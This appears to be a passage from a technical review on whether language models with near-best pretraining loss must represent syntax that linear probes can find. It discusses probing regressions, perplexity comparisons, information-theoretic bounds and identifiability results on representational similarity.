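They trained three syntax probes on the Penn Treebank. One was the usual structural probe. The second, the orthogonal probe, rotates the vectors and then stretches or shrinks each dimension. The third, the head-word probe, picks each word's parent in the tree, so it has to get the direction of every link right. For each model they chose a layer that did well on the treebank, ran the probe on BLiMP's grammatical sentences, and fitted a line across the 32 models:

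BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ · probing score + ε

They did the same with their control probe for GloVe distances.

| Probe | Slope β₁ | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head-word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
| GloVe control | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 |

A slope of 0.133 means that ten more points of UUAS go with 1.3 more points of BLiMP accuracy. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.30, so the true gain could be zero or as much as three points. That interval is too wide to support Agarwal and colleagues' claim that probing "does not at all predict" BLiMP performance. A strong relation is still unlikely, because the observed correlation was only 0.28, and a true correlation of 0.5 would have reached significance about five times in six with 32 independent models. But many of the models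 belong to the same families and are not really independent, which weakens this evidence.

The control predicted BLiMP scores almost as well as the structural probe. A second version of the control, trained at the layers that suited the head-word probe, had the only significant slope on the whole benchmark (0.043, p = 0.031). Even the weak relation in the first row may therefore reflect the general quality of the vectors.

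Agarwal and colleagues report BLiMP accuracy but no pretraining losses, so their study does not test the rediscovery hypothesis directly. BLiMP accuracy depends only on which of two sentences gets the higher probability, whereas the loss averages over every token of ordinary text. The two can move in opposite directions, as they did in the BERTs trained to promote or suppress syntactic attention.

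BLiMP groups its 67 sets of sentence pairs into 13 grammatical phenomena. After correction for multiple tests, the syntax probes predicted accuracy on only one, anaphor agreement, in which a word such as "herself" must match the noun it refers to. The structural probe's slope for this phenomenon was 0.165 (p = 0.019, adjusted R² 0.268). Agarwal and colleagues doubt this result because the control probe, which is for word meaning, predicted accuracy on another phenomenon, irregular forms, just as well (p = 0.009, adjusted R² 0.299). The syntax probe's result might therefore be due to chance.

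That caution is reasonable, but the comparison is imperfect. Getting irregular forms such as "broke" and "broken" right depends largely on knowing individual words, which the control measures. The control did not predict performance on anaphor agreement, and adding it to the regression left the structural probe's slope almost unchanged, at 0.168. The better reason for doubt is that the head-word probe, which also measures syntax, showed no such relation.

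Agarwal and colleagues also looked at single edges in the tree. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", a model has to connect "aggravate" with "prints", not "vase", to choose the plural verb. They checked whether the structural probe found this edge in the same sentences where the model preferred the correct verb. In three of the four difficult test sets, the two results matched (both right or both wrong) in 40 to 60% of sentences for most models. Unrelated results would often match at about this rate. For example, if the probe finds the edge in 70% of sentences and the model is right in 60%, they agree by chance in 54%.

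Despite the mismatch, the models may still use syntax to choose verbs. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that the structural probe is poor at links between distant words, and these test sets deliberately put other words between subject and verb. A model may also use the link at a different layer from the one probed, and UUAS can differ greatly between layers, as it did in T5 3B.

### Larger models and more readable grammar

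Other comparisons show a clear trend with size. In *Holmes*, Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues trained linear probes for 59 models on 208 datasets, covering word structure, syntax, meaning, reasoning and discourse. They wanted broader coverage because researchers in 274 earlier probing studies had tested only three models on more than a fifth of the tasks. Probing scores rose with model size, and those for word structure and syntax kept rising beyond 350 million weights.

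Next-token models did worse than encoders, and even those with 70 billion weights represented words less stably than encoders with 110 million. Part of this gap may arise because an encoder's vector for a word can draw on the whole sentence, while a next-token model's vector can draw only on that word and the ones before it. Waldis and colleagues also probed only the last layer, where syntax is often harder to detect than in the middle layers.

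Instruction tuning, which trains a pretrained model to follow requests, improved scores for word structure and syntax too. This training isn't designed to improve prediction of ordinary text, so the higher scores probably didn't come from a lower pretraining loss.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, probed for something simpler than a parse tree: whether a sentence is grammatical at all. They averaged the vectors of grammatical sentences and those of ungrammatical ones, and used the difference between the two averages as the probe:

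θ = μ(grammatical) − μ(ungrammatical)

The probe labels a sentence grammatical if θ · x is above zero, where x is the sentence's centred vector. Li and Kim fitted it on example sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested it on BLiMP. They counted a dataset as a success if the probe's accuracy was significantly higher than that of a probe fitted on shuffled labels and the difference was at least five points.

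Among 25 next-token models, Pythia-14M succeeded on the smallest share of the 67 datasets (13.4%) and Qwen3-14B on the largest (94.0%). These percentages are shares of datasets, not accuracies. In a later test, the five models with the strongest signals averaged only 66.6% accuracy in English, where guessing would give 50%. Still, the success rate rose strongly with model size, and every model except Pythia-14M succeeded on at least 27 datasets.

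Larger models usually have a lower loss, so both studies fit the idea that better prediction makes grammar easier for probes to find. But they can't separate the effect of prediction from the effect of size. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) trained classifiers with representations of different sizes. As the representations shrank, accuracy on the classifiers' own task stayed the same, while probing accuracy for linguistic properties fell. A larger network may simply have room for information that its task doesn't require. Similarly, among Liu's Transformers, a larger model scored 6.9 points higher on a probe at almost the same loss.

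### When probes and sentence probabilities disagree

Grammatical sentences can be easier to tell from ungrammatical ones using a model's vectors than using its probabilities. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged copies of them by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They trained linear probes on the vectors of six models, with 1 to 9 billion weights, to tell the originals from the damaged copies.

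The probe then separated acceptable from unacceptable sentences in three English benchmarks, including BLiMP, better than the models' probabilities did. On pairs of grammatical sentences that differed in plausibility, the probabilities did better. Probe scores and probabilities were only weakly correlated.

Li and Kim's results on BLiMP were more mixed. At picking the better sentence in each pair, their probe ranged from 13.4 points worse than sentence probability to 6.9 points better, and it did relatively better in larger models. Their probe was simpler than Wang and colleagues' and always read the last layer, while Wang and colleagues chose the best layer. These differences could explain much of the gap between the two sets of results.

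Li and Kim also checked whether their probe was only detecting probable sentences. They fitted it on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, so that the ungrammatical sentences were the more probable. Accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model. They conclude that a model's vectors can hold grammatical information that its output probabilities don't reflect.

There is also a simple reason why even a perfect predictor's probabilities would fail to separate the two kinds of sentence. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2026), write the probability of a sentence s as a sum over the messages m that a speaker might want to express:

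P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m)

Here g records whether the speaker expresses the message grammatically, and the sum covers both cases. Suppose speakers make an error with a small probability ε, and K different errors are possible. For two sentences with the same message that differ by a single error, P(m) cancels and the ratio of their probabilities is about

P(grammatical) / P(ungrammatical) ≈ K / ε

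If one sentence in 100 has an error and there are 50 possible errors, the grammatical version of a sentence is 5,000 times as probable as a version with one particular error. If the two sentences express different messages, the ratio also depends on how probable each message is, which can outweigh the effect of the error. GPT-2, for example, gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons.

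Minimal pairs such as those in BLiMP avoid most of this problem because the two sentences convey similar messages. When sentences are unrelated, even a model with zero excess loss can do poorly at separating grammatical from ungrammatical ones by probability. A disagreement between probes and probabilities therefore doesn't show that a model predicts well without representing grammar. In these studies, probes can often read more grammar from the vectors than the probabilities suggest.

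### Losses from different tokenisers

Relating probing scores to loss requires losses on the same scale, which released models seldom have. Pretraining loss is usually averaged per token, and token length depends on the tokeniser. A model with longer tokens makes fewer predictions over the same text, and each prediction is harder.

Suppose one model splits a text of 1,000 bytes into 250 tokens and has a loss of 2.0 nats per token. A second model splits it into 200 tokens and has a loss of 2.4 nats. The second looks worse, but its total is 480 nats against the first model's 500. Dividing the total by the length of the text removes the effect of the tokeniser:

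bits per byte = (loss in nats per token × number of tokens) / (number of bytes × ln 2)

The first model needs 0.72 bits per byte and the second 0.69, so the second predicts the text better.

Converting losses to bits per byte does not make all of them comparable. Many older models replace rare words with an "unknown" marker and give no probability to the actual spelling, which makes their task easier. A masked model's loss also cannot be compared with a next-token model's, because the tasks differ. No single loss could therefore rank all 32 of Agarwal's models.

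### Perplexity against syntactic accuracy

Older studies compared perplexity with the grammar of a model's output, usually in small models that the researchers had trained themselves. In *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020) trained four kinds of neural network on 1 to 42 million tokens of news text and ran 34 sets of syntactic tests on them. One test uses sentences such as "The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home". A reader is likely to take "kicked" as the main verb and stumble at "found". A model that has learned the structure should assign "found" a higher probability when "forgotten" replaces "kicked", because "forgotten" can't be the main verb.

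The type of network affected syntactic accuracy more than the amount of data did, and perplexity predicted that accuracy poorly. With the largest dataset, an ordinary recurrent network had a perplexity of 57.1, while a network that also learned from parse trees had a worse perplexity of 69.6. Yet models trained on parse trees did better on the syntactic tests. Hu and colleagues caution that perplexities from different dataset sizes are not strictly comparable because the vocabularies differ. *On the Predictive Power of Neural Language Models* (2020) handled this problem by calculating perplexity separately within each training vocabulary.

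*Structural Guidance for Transformer Language Models* (2021) avoided the problem by using GPT-2's tokeniser for all its models. After training on the same text, the models had very similar perplexities but very different syntactic accuracy, and those that also learned to produce parse trees were more accurate. In *Composition, Attention, or Both?* (2022), some models trained on parse trees had better perplexity but worse syntactic accuracy than others. Both studies calculated the perplexity of models trained on parse trees using the correct parse of each test sentence. The ordinary models had no such parse, so equal perplexity doesn't mean that the two kinds of model predict text exactly equally well.

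Pérez-Mayos, Ballesteros and Wanner (2021) made the closest comparison of perplexity with a probing score in *How much pretraining data do language models need to learn syntax?* They applied the structural probe to 12 RoBERTa models that another team had trained on samples of Wikipedia and self-published books. For each amount of text, that team tried 10 or 25 training configurations and released the three models with the lowest perplexity.

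| Training text | UUAS, model 1 | UUAS, model 2 | UUAS, model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion tokens | 70.8 | 72.9 | 77.2 |
| 100 million tokens | 68.5 | 70.0 | 69.4 |
| 10 million tokens | 61.5 | 62.0 | 60.1 |
| 1 million tokens | 57.0 | 55.8 | 55.8 |

UUAS rises with the amount of training text, as the rediscovery hypothesis predicts. But the first and third models in the top row differ by 6.5 points in UUAS and only 0.09 in perplexity, which would be 0.02 nats if perplexity were about 4. Both models came from ordinary training and were among the best three of ten, so this pair is good evidence that models with near-best loss can have different probing scores. The 6.5-point gap is almost as large as the largest drop that the penalty on CoVe seems to have caused.

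Some of the gap may come from the choice of layer. Pérez-Mayos and colleagues report using layer 7 for every model, although the smallest ones have only six layers, and probes may recover syntax best at different depths in the two models. Even the lower score is more than 13 points above the score of any model trained on a million tokens, so it doesn't suggest that a model can predict well with almost no syntactic structure in its representations.

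Among the same models, perplexity has little relation to syntactic accuracy when the amount of training text is fixed. One model trained on 100 million tokens did better on Hu's tests than all three models trained on a billion. Across different amounts of text, lower perplexity was correlated with higher accuracy, though imperfectly.

*Linguistic Dependencies and Statistical Dependence* (2021) compared sentences within each model instead. It built trees by linking words that strongly affect each other's predicted probability, then compared them with the true parses. The trees were about equally accurate for sentences with low and high perplexity (R² below 0.05 in every model). This is weak evidence about excess loss, since a sentence can have high perplexity simply because its words are hard for anyone to predict.

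### Equal perplexity and equal capability

By contrast, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that models trained on the same data to the same perplexity have the same capabilities. They call this the "perplexity–capability correspondence" and use it to justify choosing between model designs by loss alone.

Much of their support comes from *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025), which studied how a model's loss on one dataset relates to its loss on other datasets and tasks. The pretraining data determined this relation. Changing the model size, tokeniser or training settings had little effect, as did replacing a Transformer such as Llama with Mamba, a very different kind of network.

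Lourie and colleagues also trained hundreds of their own models, with 4 to 134 million weights, on educational web text, putting the normalisation layers in one of two places. When they plotted accuracy on tasks such as easy science questions against loss in bits per character, both designs followed the same curve.

In an appendix, Lourie and colleagues qualify the claim. They describe the curve as possibly noisy and say that models with equal loss have a similar distribution of capabilities, which allows individual models to differ. The studies with parse trees don't contradict the claim, because the trees gave some models extra training data. The RoBERTa models are harder to reconcile with it. Those trained on the same amount of text from the same sources had similar perplexities, but two of them differed by 15 points in syntactic accuracy.

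The correspondence is based on task performance, so it provides no direct evidence about representations. Two models can answer the same number of questions correctly even though a linear probe is more successful on one model's vectors than on the other's. Liu's ordinary and adversarially trained Transformers are an example from an artificial language, and the two RoBERTa models with a 6.5-point gap in UUAS are a similar case on real text.

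### What correlations can show about an exception

Nikoulina and colleagues raised the possibility that a translation model could have a good loss but a mediocre probing score. Such a model could exist even if loss and probing score were strongly correlated across the whole group of models. For example, if the correlation were −0.8 and probing scores had a standard deviation of 5 points overall, the standard deviation among models with the same loss would still be 3 points.

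A weak correlation wouldn't confirm an exception either. Loss may fail to predict the probing score because all the models have plenty of structure and differ only in how well a particular probe recovers it. A relation is also harder to detect among models that predict similarly well, as with the pruned CoVe models.

None of these comparisons reports a model with a low loss for its kind and almost no structure that probes can find. Pythia-14M had the lowest success rate in Li and Kim's study, but it was the smallest model they tested and is unlikely to predict text well.

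The absence of an exception in these comparisons is only modest evidence that none exists, because nearly all these models, like the pruned models and checkpoints, came from ordinary training, with nothing like the penalty on CoVe.

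## What theory says a good predictor must represent

Showing that every good predictor must represent grammar takes a mathematical argument, because measuring particular models can't establish it. Nikoulina and colleagues offer a theorem that sets a minimum for how much the loss must rise when a model's vectors hold no information about an annotation. With realistic numbers, the theorem doesn't apply to parts of speech or parse trees, so it doesn't show that a model needs information about them to reach near-best loss. A simpler argument does establish part of what Nikoulina and colleagues set out to prove.

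### A theorem about missing annotations

Let S be a sentence, W one word in it, x the vector from which a model predicts W, and T an annotation of the whole sentence, such as the list of its part-of-speech tags. The theorem uses two ratios:

ρ = I(T; S) / H(S)

σ = I(W; x) / H(S)

ρ is the share of the sentence's information that the annotation carries. σ compares what the vector reveals about one word with the information in the whole sentence. Now suppose that another vector, x̃, has zero mutual information with T. If ρ is greater than 1 − σ, predicting W from x̃ instead of x raises the loss by at least roughly

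(ρ + σ − 1) · H(S)

The proof counts bits. The annotation and x̃ both come from the sentence, so together they can't contain more information than it does. They have no information in common, so their entropies add up:

H(T) + H(x̃) ≤ H(S)

The annotation takes up ρ · H(S) of the total, which leaves at most (1 − ρ) · H(S) for x̃, so x̃ can hold no more information than that about the word W. The original vector contained σ · H(S) of information about W, so at least the difference, (ρ + σ − 1) · H(S), is lost. Converting this lost information into an increase in loss assumes that the experimenter refits the output head, so that the model predicts as well as each vector allows.

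The text determines the annotation, so I(T; S) equals H(T) and ρ is a ratio of two entropies. Nikoulina's team estimated ρ by training one sequence model on the tags and another on the words, then dividing the first loss by the second. The estimates ranged from 0.17 for named entities to 0.43 for parts of speech. The annotations came out in the same order with all three kinds of sequence model, and the simplest kind, based on counts of three-token sequences, took minutes on a laptop.

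### Why the theorem does not cover these annotations

An English word has roughly 10 bits of entropy on its own and six in context, so a 20-word sentence has roughly 120 bits. A vector can't carry more information about a word than the word's own entropy, so σ is at most 10/120, or about 0.08, and the theorem requires ρ to exceed 0.92. The requirement is stricter for a next-token model, because its vector can carry at most the four bits by which context lowers the next word's entropy. That limits σ to about 0.03, so ρ must exceed 0.97.

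The estimates of ρ are less than half of that. With ρ = 0.42 and σ = 0.08, the formula gives a minimum increase of −60 bits, so it doesn't guarantee any increase. For the condition to hold at ρ = 0.43, one word would have to account for 57% of the information in its sentence. At six bits per word, that is possible only in sentences of one or two words.

The shape of a parse tree also fails the condition. A 20-word sentence has about 47 trillion possible dependency trees without crossing links, so the shape of its tree has an entropy of at most 45 bits, and ρ is at most 0.38. Nikoulina and colleagues define a parse tree as including the words themselves, which makes ρ equal to 1 and satisfies the condition. But a vector with no information about such a tree has no information about any word in the sentence, so we can't learn anything about syntax from its poor predictions.

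The bound is weak because the proof compares the information in a whole sentence with the information needed to identify a single word. With ρ at 0.42, about 70 bits of the sentence's information lie outside the tags, and a model needs at most 10 bits to identify the missing word. By this count, a vector without tag information could hold the bits the model needs. The coefficient still ranked the loss increases correctly when the team erased annotations from BERT, but the theorem can't explain this because its condition did not hold.

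### A bound from the next word's tag

Comparing one word with its tag gives a usable bound. The derivation below uses only standard identities and is not part of Nikoulina and colleagues' proof.

Let W be the next word, C its context, and x the vector that the output head reads, which the network computes from C. Let T be the tag of W, and suppose that the word determines its tag. The uncertainty about the word then splits into uncertainty about the tag and uncertainty about which word with that tag comes next. This is the chain rule of entropy:

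H(W | x) = H(T | x) + H(W | T, x)

The same equation holds with C in place of x. The lowest possible loss is H(W | C), and a model that predicts from x can't get below H(W | x). Therefore

excess loss ≥ [H(T | x) − H(T | C)] + [H(W | T, x) − H(W | T, C)]

The second bracket can't be negative, because x contains nothing that isn't already in C. Dropping it leaves

excess loss ≥ I(T; C) − I(T; x)

Whatever the context reveals about the next tag and the vector fails to preserve must appear in the loss, bit for bit.

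Suppose the next word's tag has an entropy of 3.6 bits, about the figure in Pimentel's English data, and the context reduces it by 1.4 bits, to 2.2. A model that predicts from a vector with no information about the tag would then have an excess loss of at least 1.4 bits, or 0.97 nats. That is nearly four times the increase in loss that suppressing syntactic attention caused in BERT. A model with an excess loss of only 0.05 bits must preserve at least 1.35 of the 1.4 bits.

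Some words, such as "walk", can have more than one tag. The bound still holds if T stands for the word's most common tag, or for the set of tags it can take.

Adding up the probabilities that a near-best model gives to all nouns, all verbs and so on produces a good prediction of the next word's tag. Merging words into classes can't increase a KL divergence, so this prediction's loss exceeds the best possible loss from the context by no more than the model's own excess loss. Near-best loss therefore rules out zero mutual information between the model's representations and the next word's tag. It doesn't guarantee that a linear probe will predict the tag well, because the total for nouns is a sum of many exponentials, which a single linear map can't always match.

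### What the loss leaves free

Most probing tasks concern words that the model has already read. A similar derivation covers these. Let A be any annotation of the context, such as its parse tree or the number of its subject. Then

I(A; x) ≥ I(A; W) − excess loss

If the excess loss is zero, x contains everything in the context that helps predict the next word, so whatever the next word reveals about A must also be in x. For each bit of excess loss, x can lack at most one bit of this information.

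The next word usually carries little information about the syntactic tree of the words before it. Consider a simplified language in which subjects are singular or plural equally often, a verb that agrees with the subject comes next 5% of the time, and no other word depends on the subject's number. On average, the next word carries 0.05 bits of information about that number. A model that didn't represent number at all could guess it at each such verb and predict everything else as well as possible. Its excess loss would average 0.05 bits (0.035 nats) per word, and a probe for subject number would do no better than chance.

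Real grammar affects more words than that, but how many depends on the annotation. In Parley's artificial language, lower loss required information about symbols high in the tree. In ordinary text, much of a tree may have little effect on the next word. Those parts may affect a later word, but a Transformer can attend to the earlier words again when it predicts that word, so the current top-layer vector need not hold the whole tree.

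Both bounds apply only to the vector that the output head reads. In CoVe, that vector is in the decoder, so neither bound constrains the encoder vectors that the penalty disturbed. In a masked model, it is mainly the vector at a masked word, while probes usually read the vectors of visible words.

Earlier layers are less constrained. Together, the vectors at a layer must contain the information that later layers use, but a probe that reads one vector at a time may not find it. Later layers can also compensate for invertible changes to these vectors, as CoVe's decoder can for linear ones. If the change is non-linear, the loss can stay exactly the same while a linear probe at that layer does much worse.

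### From excess loss to classification error

A small excess loss also limits the error on certain classification tasks. Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, call a task "natural" if a linear classifier can solve it from the true probabilities of the next word. To tell whether a film review is positive, for example, one can append "This movie is" and compare the probabilities of words such as "good" and "boring". If a model's excess loss is ε nats, a linear classifier that uses the model's probabilities instead of the true ones achieves

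classification loss ≤ τ + √(2B²ε / γ)

Here τ is the loss the classifier would have with the true probabilities, and B is the largest weight it gives to any word. γ measures how well the pretraining text covers the task. If the task's texts make up 1% of the pretraining contexts and appear there in the same proportions as in the task, γ is 0.01.

The square root comes from Pinsker's inequality. If the KL divergence is ε, the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the true ones add up to at most √(2ε). The output of a classifier whose weights never exceed B can therefore change by at most B√(2ε). The γ covers the case where the model's errors are concentrated in the texts the task uses.

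The usefulness of this guarantee depends heavily on B and γ. The loss in the formula can be the hinge loss, for which a classifier that always outputs zero scores 1. With ε = 0.01 and B and γ both equal to 1, the square-root term is 0.14, so the guarantee is useful. If the words that distinguish the classes have little probability and B has to be 10, the term grows to 1.41, which is worse than the score from always outputting zero and so guarantees nothing. The term also reaches 1.41 if B stays at 1 but γ is 0.01. Saunshi and colleagues describe this as a worst case and give a less pessimistic version of γ that depends on how the model's errors are distributed.

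The formula describes output probabilities, but a probe reads the hidden vector used to compute them. Saunshi and colleagues first extend the formula to the average of all words' output vectors, weighted by each word's probability. They extend it to the hidden vector only by assuming that this vector is linearly related to the average. In GPT-2, the best linear fit left 18% to 39% of the squared length of the averages unexplained, depending on the text. Classifiers also did better with the hidden vectors than the theory explains. On a set of film reviews, for instance, accuracy was 87.5% with the hidden vectors and 83.3% with the averages.

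The theory suits the task of predicting whether the next word is a noun, because the answer depends directly on the next-word probabilities. The shape of the syntax tree over the preceding words usually isn't a linear function of those probabilities. The task's τ is then large, and the theory gives no strong guarantee even for a perfect language model, such as the look-up table that Liu's team built from true probabilities.

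### Equal predictions and equal vectors

Other theoretical work compares two models and asks whether similar predictions require similar vectors. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, start from a known result called linear identifiability. It applies to any model that computes its probabilities as

q(y | c) = exp(f(c) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(c) · g(y′))

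where f(c) is the top-layer vector for context c, g(y) is the output vector for token y, and the sum runs over all tokens y′. GPT-style models have this form. Dividing the probability of one token by that of a fixed token y₀ removes the sum:

log [q(y | c) / q(y₀ | c)] = f(c) · (g(y) − g(y₀))

If two models always give the same probabilities, these products must be equal for every token and context. If enough tokens have output vectors that point in different directions, it follows that f(c) = M f′(c), where f′ gives the other model's vectors and M is the same invertible matrix for every context. The two models' vectors then differ only by a choice of coordinates.

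The result requires "diversity", meaning that the context vectors and the differences between output vectors each span every dimension. Nielsen and colleagues consider this easy to satisfy in a model like GPT-2, which has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) drops this requirement and studies linear properties. In one such property, the vector from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the vector from "lucky" to "luckiest". Under suitable conditions, either all models that make the same predictions have a given linear property or none do.

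Two models with identical predictions and the same number of dimensions therefore have the same best linear probing scores at the top layer. A linear probe with weights v on the first model's vectors gives the same outputs as one with weights Mᵀv on the second's. Likewise, a structural probe with matrix B on the first model's vectors gives the same outputs as one with matrix BM on the second's.

Identical predictions are a much stronger condition than equal loss, because two models with the same average loss can make their errors on different words. But models with zero excess loss all make identical predictions, because each gives the true probabilities. If they also meet the diversity condition and have vectors of equal size, they all have the same top-layer scores, regardless of how they were trained.

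### Nearly equal predictions with different vectors

No trained model reaches zero excess loss, and Nielsen and colleagues prove that the result can fail with even a small error. The KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small while their vectors remain far from any linear relation.

The proof starts with a model whose output vectors all have the same length and whose context vectors are each closest in angle to the output vector of the token the model predicts. It builds a second model by permuting the output vectors among the tokens and moving each context vector with its predicted token's output vector, keeping the angle between them. Both models predict the same token in every context. As the output vectors get longer, both give that token nearly all the probability, and the KL divergence between the two models shrinks to zero. The context vectors don't change as this happens,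 and no matrix can turn one model's context vectors into the other's.

Four words and two dimensions are enough to show the effect on a probe. Suppose that each context allows only one next word and that the models compute these context vectors:

| Next word | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| dog | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| ran | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| sat | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

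Each word's output vector points in the same direction as the context vector in its row but is 10 times as long. Both models therefore give the right word a probability of 99.99%, for a loss of about 0.0001 nats. In the first model, the two coordinates add up to 1 before a noun and −1 before a verb, so a linear probe for the next word's part of speech is always right. In the second, the nouns lie at opposite ends of one axis and the verbs at opposite ends of the other. No straight line separates nouns from verbs, so the best linear probe gets only three of the four right. A small non-linear probe would still get all four, as we would expect from the bound on the next word's tag.

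In a simulation of the construction, Nielsen and colleagues increased the length of the output vectors from 3 to 18. The KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when two sets of vectors are linearly related, never rose above 0.001.

The construction relies on near-certain predictions, which natural text seldom allows. After "She poured the", a good model has to give "tea", "coffee" and "milk" the right probabilities, which restricts where the context vector can lie relative to all three output vectors. In other contexts, "tea" is a likely next word alongside "cake" or "water", so a model can't freely swap the output vectors of common words.

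Even so, the loss leaves the representation considerable freedom. Suppose 20 tokens share nearly all the probability after some context. Matching their proportions fixes 19 log-ratios, while a vector in a model the size of BERT-base has 768 dimensions. In the other 749, the only requirement is that the remaining tokens stay improbable. How the vector ranks those tokens hardly affects the loss, but it can affect a linear probe's results. Nielsen and colleagues similarly note that often only a few next tokens are plausible.

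The evidence from trained networks comes from image classification. Two networks trained on the same ten-class task reached test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 but arranged their classes differently. One placed images of trucks between those of cars and ships, and the other placed them between cars and horses. The canonical correlation between the two networks' vectors was 0.55. This shows that networks with nearly equal loss can learn different vectors, but it is a poor test of the theorem because the KL divergence between the two networks was over 1.1. The vectors also had only two dimensions. In a separate test on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar vectors, so such differences may be less common in large models than the theorem allows.

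Work from 2024 found the same weakness of KL divergence for properties of language models other than vectors, according to *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026), a wider study of when data determine a model's representations.

Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, proves a more favourable result about the read-out subspace, the set of log-probability patterns that a model's output head can produce. For two models of equal rank, the upper bound on the difference between their read-out subspaces grows with the square root of the excess loss. This doesn't contradict the permutation argument, because two models can share a read-out subspace and still place individual contexts differently within it. The bound is also weak if a constant that depends on the true probabilities of the language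 is small.

Picozzi also compared ten released models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. For each pair of contexts in a fixed set, the study measured the distance between a model's two next-token distributions, then checked whether these distances ranked the pairs in the same order across models. The average rank correlation was 0.88, compared with 0.61 for distances between last-layer vectors, so the models were more alike in their predictions than in the geometry of their vectors. But linear maps can change the distances between vectors in ways that a probe could undo, so the lower correlation doesn't mean that probing scores would differ as much.

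### Logit distance

KL divergence misses the rearrangement because it weights each token's error by the token's probability. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, replace it with a measure that counts all tokens equally. A logit is the score f(c) · g(y) that a token receives before the softmax. After centring each model's logits so that they average zero, the squared logit distance is

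d² = E ‖u(c) − u′(c)‖²

where u(c) and u′(c) are the two models' lists of logits for context c. In the four-word example, the KL divergence is about 0.0005 but d² is 200, because the models disagree strongly about which wrong words are least likely.

A small logit distance does guarantee similar vectors. For vectors with m dimensions, the mean canonical correlation is at least

1 − d² / (m · μ)

where μ is the variance of the first model's logits in the direction where they vary least, leaving out directions that the model can't use at all. Nielsen and colleagues also prove a result about probes. If a linear probe recovers an annotation's probabilities exactly from one model, some linear probe on the other model recovers them with a KL divergence of at most a constant times d². The constant is larger if the first probe needs large weights when written as a combination of output vectors.

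The pretraining loss controls KL divergence, so it would help to bound the logit distance by the KL divergence. Nielsen and colleagues do this for models that give every token a probability of at least τ (a different quantity from Saunshi's τ):

d² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) · KL

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so the factor in front of the KL divergence is at least 23 million. Even at a KL divergence of 0.01 nats, the bound would allow a squared logit distance of 230,000. The paper shows that the dependence on τ is close to the best possible, at least for a symmetric variant of KL divergence, so a better proof is unlikely to tighten the bound much.

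### A distillation test with probes

Nielsen and colleagues tested the consequences for probing through distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. They used generated images, each showing a bird from one of 33 species with one of 33 attributes altered, such as the colour of the breast. They trained the teacher on both species and attribute labels, so that a linear probe could read the attribute from its ten-dimensional vectors. The students learned only from the teacher's species predictions. Some minimised the KL divergence, and others minimised a logit distance based on either absolute or squared differences.

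| Network | Species accuracy | Attribute accuracy of a linear probe | KL divergence from teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.645 |
| Student trained on absolute logit differences | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.151 |
| Student trained on squared logit differences | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.173 |

Guessing the attribute would be right about 3% of the time. The KL student classified species as accurately as its teacher, but a linear probe could read almost nothing about the attribute from its vectors. The student needed little of that information to predict the species label. The logit students kept much more of it, apparently because the teacher's scores for unlikely species varied with the attribute.

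The KL student looks like the case that Nikoulina's team had in mind, a good predictor with a very poor probing score, but its worse match to the teacher's probabilities weakens the comparison. On test images, its KL divergence from the teacher was about four times that of the logit students (last column), although it had trained on exactly that measure. Its species accuracy was slightly higher, but the equivalent for a language model would be how often the most probable word is right, which is not the pretraining loss.

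In a test on 100 classes of everyday images, the KL divergences were closer together, at 1.29 for the KL student and 1.32 to 1.33 for the logit students. The canonical correlation with the teacher was 0.52 for the KL student and about 0.77 for the logit students. This is better evidence that networks equally far from a teacher in KL divergence can differ in how much of the teacher's linear structure they keep. But none of these students was close to its teacher, and the test did not probe for attributes.

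Nielsen and colleagues leave experiments on language models to future work. They acknowledge that ordinary cross-entropy training often produces linearly similar vectors, although their theory gives only weak guarantees of this. They suggest that the early phase of training may be one cause.
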